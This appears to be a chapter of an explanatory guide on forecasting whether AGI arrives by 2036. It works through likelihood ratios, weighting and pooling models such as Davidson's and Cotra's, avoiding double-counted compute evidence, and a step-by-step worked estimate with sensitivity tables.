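The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Davidson's central estimate of 8% corresponds to odds of 8 to 92. Raising it to 50%, or even odds, therefore requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 92/8, or 11.5.

| Starting probability | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
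|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 99 |
| 4% | 11% | 29% | 56% | 24 |
| 8% | 21% | 47% | 72% | 11.5 |
| 18% | 40% | 69% | 87% | 4.6 |

The forecaster has to estimate two probabilities for each piece of evidence, and it is easy to stop after one. Suppose she thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing AI systems as capable as today's if AGI is less than ten years away. She can't use that estimate until she also estimates the chance of seeing such systems if AGI is much further off. If that chance is 30%, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and a prior of 8% rises to 15%.

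A large ratio may mean that the base rate left out the main cause. A reader of *Multitudinous outside views* describes a 2020 forecasting question about whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive at the end of the year. Another forecaster started from the 0.3% chance of death for American women of her age and objected that 10% was implausibly far from it. Moving from 0.3% to 10% does require a ratio of about 37, but the reader thought that base rate was a poor starting point because most of the risk people had in mind did not come from natural causes.

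Updating works best when the forecaster knows exactly which evidence the base rate already includes. Davidson's estimate leaves out what AI systems can do, how they work and what AI researchers believe, so a forecaster can use any of these to update it.

### Weighting models by their record

A forecaster who can't decide between several models can use their past predictions to weight them. She gives each model an initial weight, multiplies it by the probability the model assigned to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

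Davidson reweights forecasting rules using the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. Suppose two rules start with equal weights, and the first implied a 50% chance of no AGI by then, while the second implied 25%. Multiplying each rule's weight by its probability gives 0.25 and 0.125. Rescaled to sum to 1, the new weights are two thirds and one third.

In another of his calculations, the first-trial probability could be 1/10, 1/100 or 1/1000, with equal initial weights. After 64 years without AGI, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4%. The 1/10 value loses most of its weight because it implied only a 12% chance of going that long without success. TheEOther two weights are still close because AGI by 2020 was not very likely under either value.

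Davidson's overall 8% comes from initial weights of 30% each on calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% on AGI being impossible. He warns that these initial weights must ignore the failure to develop AGI so far, because a forecaster who gives an optimistic rule a low weight for having been wrong, and then reduces that weight for the same reason, counts the failure twice.

Models that predict a measured series can be tested more often. Extending METR's series at its slower and faster rates gave forecasts of about 13 and 45 hours for September 2026, when the actual time horizon was about 40 hours. How much this result shifts the weights on the two trends depends on the error assumed for each model. If both models' forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 2, equal weights become about 79% for the faster trend and 21% for the slower. If the typical error is a factor of 1.5,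 they become 98% and 2%. A forecaster who underestimates the noise in a series can become nearly certain of a trend after a single observation.

### When none of the models is right

The procedure just described is called Bayesian model averaging. It assumes that one of the models on the list is exactly right. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls it "soft model selection", because it spreads the weight across the models only until there is enough data to select one.

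Minka's example uses three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a group if it lies inside at least two of them, and each of three models predicts that a point belongs if it lies inside that model's own circle. A majority vote of the models is always correct. Model averaging instead puts more and more weight on the model with the lowest error rate, so its predictions get worse as data accumulate. This would eventually happen even if the error rates were as close as 20% and 19.99%.

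The weights can quickly become lopsided. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (2011), calculate that a model with 95 correct answers out of 100 gets 17 times the weight of one with 94. With the same accuracies on 1,000 examples, the ratio would be more than two trillion.

Their alternative is to weight combinations of models rather than individual models. They took ten decision trees (programs that classify a case by applying a series of tests to it) and gave each tree one, two or three votes, in every possible arrangement, which produced 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. They then weighted each combination by how well it fitted the data.

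| Method | Average accuracy on 50 data sets |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.6% |
| One decision tree | 82.4% |
| Bagging (equal votes for trees trained on different samples) | 82.8% |
| Boosting (later trees concentrate on earlier mistakes) | 83.6% |
| Bayesian model combination | 83.9% |

Model averaging did worse than a single decision tree. Model combination did better than boosting, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results are stronger evidence against model averaging than for replacing it with model combination.

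AGI forecasters can't copy this method because they don't have a large set of known outcomes to test 59,049 committees on. But they can apply the same idea by adding mixed models to their list before assigning weights. For example, the time horizon might double every four months until spending slows, and every seven months after that. A forecaster who considers only the two pure trends, and gives the faster one 98% of the weight after one good forecast, will be badly unprepared for the slowdown.

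### Pooling the answers

A forecaster can also take each model's answer as given and average them. If three forecasts of AGI by 2036 are 3%, 20% and 60%, their mean is 28%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = (0.031 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.226

This corresponds to a probability of 18%. The two methods differ most when one forecast is close to zero. If the 3% were 0.01%, the ordinary mean would fall only slightly, to 27%, but the geometric method would give 3%. Under the geometric method, one extremely confident sceptic can therefore outweigh all the other forecasters.

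Epoch AI combines models' forecasts using the ordinary mean because it treats the models' assumptions as mutually exclusive. If there is a 50% chance that Cotra's assumptions are right, and AGI has a 47% chance of arriving by 2050 if they are, that possibility contributes 23.5 percentage points to the total. The total probability is the sum of such contributions. Epoch AI uses the geometric mean of odds to combine forecasts from people who have each considered all the evidence. One advantage of this method is that when new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too.

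The geometric mean is a disputed default for combining expert forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric method gives 3.2%. The ordinary mean is correct if exactly one of the experts is right, but the case for combining their odds is stronger if each has part of the relevant information. The choice depends on why the forecasts disagree, and readers can't tell that from the numbers alone.

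Epoch AI's average of the five models had a median of 2089, but none of the models had a median near that year. The two separate possibilities, AGI around the middle of the century or AGI a very long time away, would have been more useful for planning than a date between them.

Treating Davidson's estimate as one model among several is also a problem. It doesn't conflict with Cotra's, because Davidson deliberately ignored the evidence she used. A weather forecaster who has seen today's satellite images would average her forecast with the frequency of rain in October only if she doubted her ability to read the images. Similarly, giving weight to a base rate after using more detailed evidence makes sense when forecasters doubt their reading of that evidence, as with Kahneman and Tversky's correction toward the class average.

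### Where do the weights come from?

Luke Muehlhauser advises forecasters to combine several models, giving more weight to those that are more relevant and reliable, and then to adjust the result if they know something about what causes the outcome. Someone choosing a restaurant might predict how much she will enjoy each one by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and her usual preference for Asian food. If she then eats a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, she should change her prediction, even though none of those sources covers the fruit's effect.

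The restaurant is an easy case because she has eaten many meals and knows which sources to trust. For AGI, even people who work together disagree about the weights. Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted the five models, and their weights for Cotra's model ranged from 14% to 83%. Applied to the models' figures for 2050, the weights from the people at those two extremes give about a 16% and a 41% chance of AGI. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, moved its dates much earlier. Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a shift of weight from reference classes to causal models.

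One forum contributor, who claimed no special expertise, published a full set of personal weights for forecasting AGI after about 40 hours of work. The contributor gave 20% to their own model and 80% to other people's models and forecasts. The 80% included Davidson's framework, expert surveys, and 10% each for people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late. To correct for bias, the contributor also delayed the dates in half of the 80% by seven years. The result was a 7% chance of AGI by 2030 and 25% by 2050.

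Publishing the weights let readers find the weak points. One reader objected to the two 10% shares because they seemed to include whatever opinions were available, regardless of how well reasoned they were. The seven-year correction was also a gut feeling, so the final percentages are less the product of calculation than they appear.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo objects to the practice of applying some "outside" methods, adding "inside" ones if you feel expert enough, and combining the answers with weights chosen by intuition. He admits he has done this himself. He says that Philip Tetlock, who studied the best forecasters in large tournaments, doesn't recommend it, and that the tournaments don't support it.

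He is right about what the tournaments tested. Tetlock's winning team pooled forecasts from many volunteers and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. Its success is evidence for combining many people's judgements on questions that resolve fairly soon, not for one person's ability to choose good weights for five models of AGI. A reader defended heavy use of outside views, arguing that for most people the method needn't be very reliable to improve on what they would otherwise do. That may well be true of someone who would have relied on a single vivid scenario, but it doesn't help decide whether Cotra's model should get a weight of 14% or 83%.

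A reasonable compromise is to use intuitive weights openly and report how much the answer depends on them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining methods is most misleading when they look independent but aren't. For AGI forecasts, the main danger is that many of the methods depend on the growth of compute. That growth helps produce the trends in time horizons and benchmark scores, and Cotra's and Erdil's causal models both rely on it. It also raises Davidson's base rate from 4% when he counts calendar years to about 15% when he counts increases in compute.

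Suppose a forecaster starts from the 15% and updates on the abilities of today's AI systems, using a likelihood ratio of 10, to reach 64%. Starting from the 4%, she would have reached 29%. But AI systems are so capable in large part because developers used far more compute, and the 15% already allows for growth in compute. To avoid counting that growth twice, she should ask how surprising today's systems are given the growth. If that lowers the ratio from 10 to 4, the 15% rises to 41%.

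The same care is needed when combining evidence of the same type. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index have both grown quickly. If each had a likelihood ratio of 4 and they were independent, their joint ratio would be 16, which would raise a 4% forecast to 40%. If the forecaster could have inferred almost everything relevant in the index from the time horizons, the joint ratio would be close to 4 and the forecast would rise to about 14%. The two series measure many of the same models, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

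Personal forecasts also overlap with models. Cotra's personal forecast came from her own model with changed inputs, and in Epoch AI's review, staff who gave more weight to the model tended to give more weight to the forecast. Epoch AI averaged models and personal forecasts separately, which avoids counting her view twice in the same average. Combining the two averages would count it twice.

### The 2036 question, step by step

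The steps below combine the tools, assuming that it is the end of 2026 and nobody has built AGI. No estimate uses the same piece of evidence twice. Numbers based on judgement are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

1. **Fix the definition.** Here it is Davidson's definition of AGI, including the condition on cost.
2. **Choose a base rate.** Davidson's 4.6%, for a world without AGI by 2025, becomes about 4% with one year less before the deadline.
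3. **Update once on what AI systems can do.** Treat time horizons, benchmark scores and the weaker results on real work as a single body of evidence. Judge how likely it was, given the growth in compute and research, if AGI is coming by 2036 (50%) and if it isn't (5%). The ratio is 10, and 4% becomes 29%.
4. **Make a second estimate from the trend.** Divide the future into cases that exclude one another, and use causal reasoning to judge how likely each case is and how likely AGI would be in it.
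5. **Pool the two estimates.** Choose how much weight each deserves, here half.
6. **Compare the result with other people's forecasts, but don't average them in.** Those people have seen most of the same evidence.
7. **Change each judgement in turn** and record how far the answer moves.

The table gives the cases for the fourth step.

| What happens to the time horizon | Chance of this case | Chance of AGI by 2036 in this case | Contribution |
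|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps doubling about every four months | 35% | 70% | 24.5 points |
| Its doubling time returns to about seven months | 35% | 35% | 12.3 points |
| It stalls within a few years | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |

The contributions add up to 38%. The first case gets a high chance of AGI because the trend would pass a working year in about 2028, leaving eight years to deal with cost and untidy work. In the second case, even a thousandfold gap between software tasks and the hardest kinds of work would close only shortly before the deadline. Limits on spending and electricity are the main reason to give the third case as much as 30%. Analogies can help the forecaster notice a case she has left out. The comparison with nuclear fission, for instance, suggests a sharp acceleration once AI improves its own successors, and she could add that case as a fourth row.

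The average of 29% and 38% is 34%. The geometric mean of their odds also gives 34%, so the pooling method doesn't matter here. Lifland's forecast gives AGI a slightly better than 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, while AI researchers in 2023 gave it even odds only by 2047. An estimate of about one in three falls between these forecasts, which is mildly reassuring but adds no independent support.

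The next table changes one judgement at a time.

| Judgement | Value used | Alternatives | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4% | 2% or 10% | 28% or 45% |
| Likelihood ratio for today's AI systems | 10 | 3 or 30 | 25% or 47% |
| Chance that the trend stalls, with the rest split equally | 30% | 50% or 10% | 29% or 39% |
| Chance of AGI if fast growth continues | 70% | 40% or 90% | 29% or 37% |
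| Chance of AGI if growth slows | 35% | 15% or 55% | 30% or 37% |
| Chance of AGI if the trend stalls | 5% | 0% or 10% | 33% or 35% |
| Weight on the updated base rate | 50% | 100% or 0% | 29% or 38% |

The base rate and the likelihood ratio have the largest effects, so the forecaster would gain more from studying how surprising today's AI systems are than from refining her estimate of the chance of AGI after a stall.

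No single change moves the answer by more than 13 points, but several judgements could easily be wrong in the same direction. Someone sceptical about AI will probably choose a low base rate, a low ratio and a high chance of a stall. Using the lower-scoring alternatives for all of the first six judgements, while still weighting the two estimates equally, gives an answer of 10%. Using the higher-scoring ones gives 72%. That range gives a better idea of how much informed people might disagree than any single row of the table.

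The forecaster can use later measurements to revise the chances of the three cases. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every four months throughout 2027. If such doubling had a 90% chance in the first case, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, their weights would change from 35%, 35% and 30% to about 66%, 15% and 19%. The trend estimate would rise from 38% to about 53%. She should also include the new measurements when she reconsiders the likelihood ratio in the third step, but should not update the pooled answer on them again.
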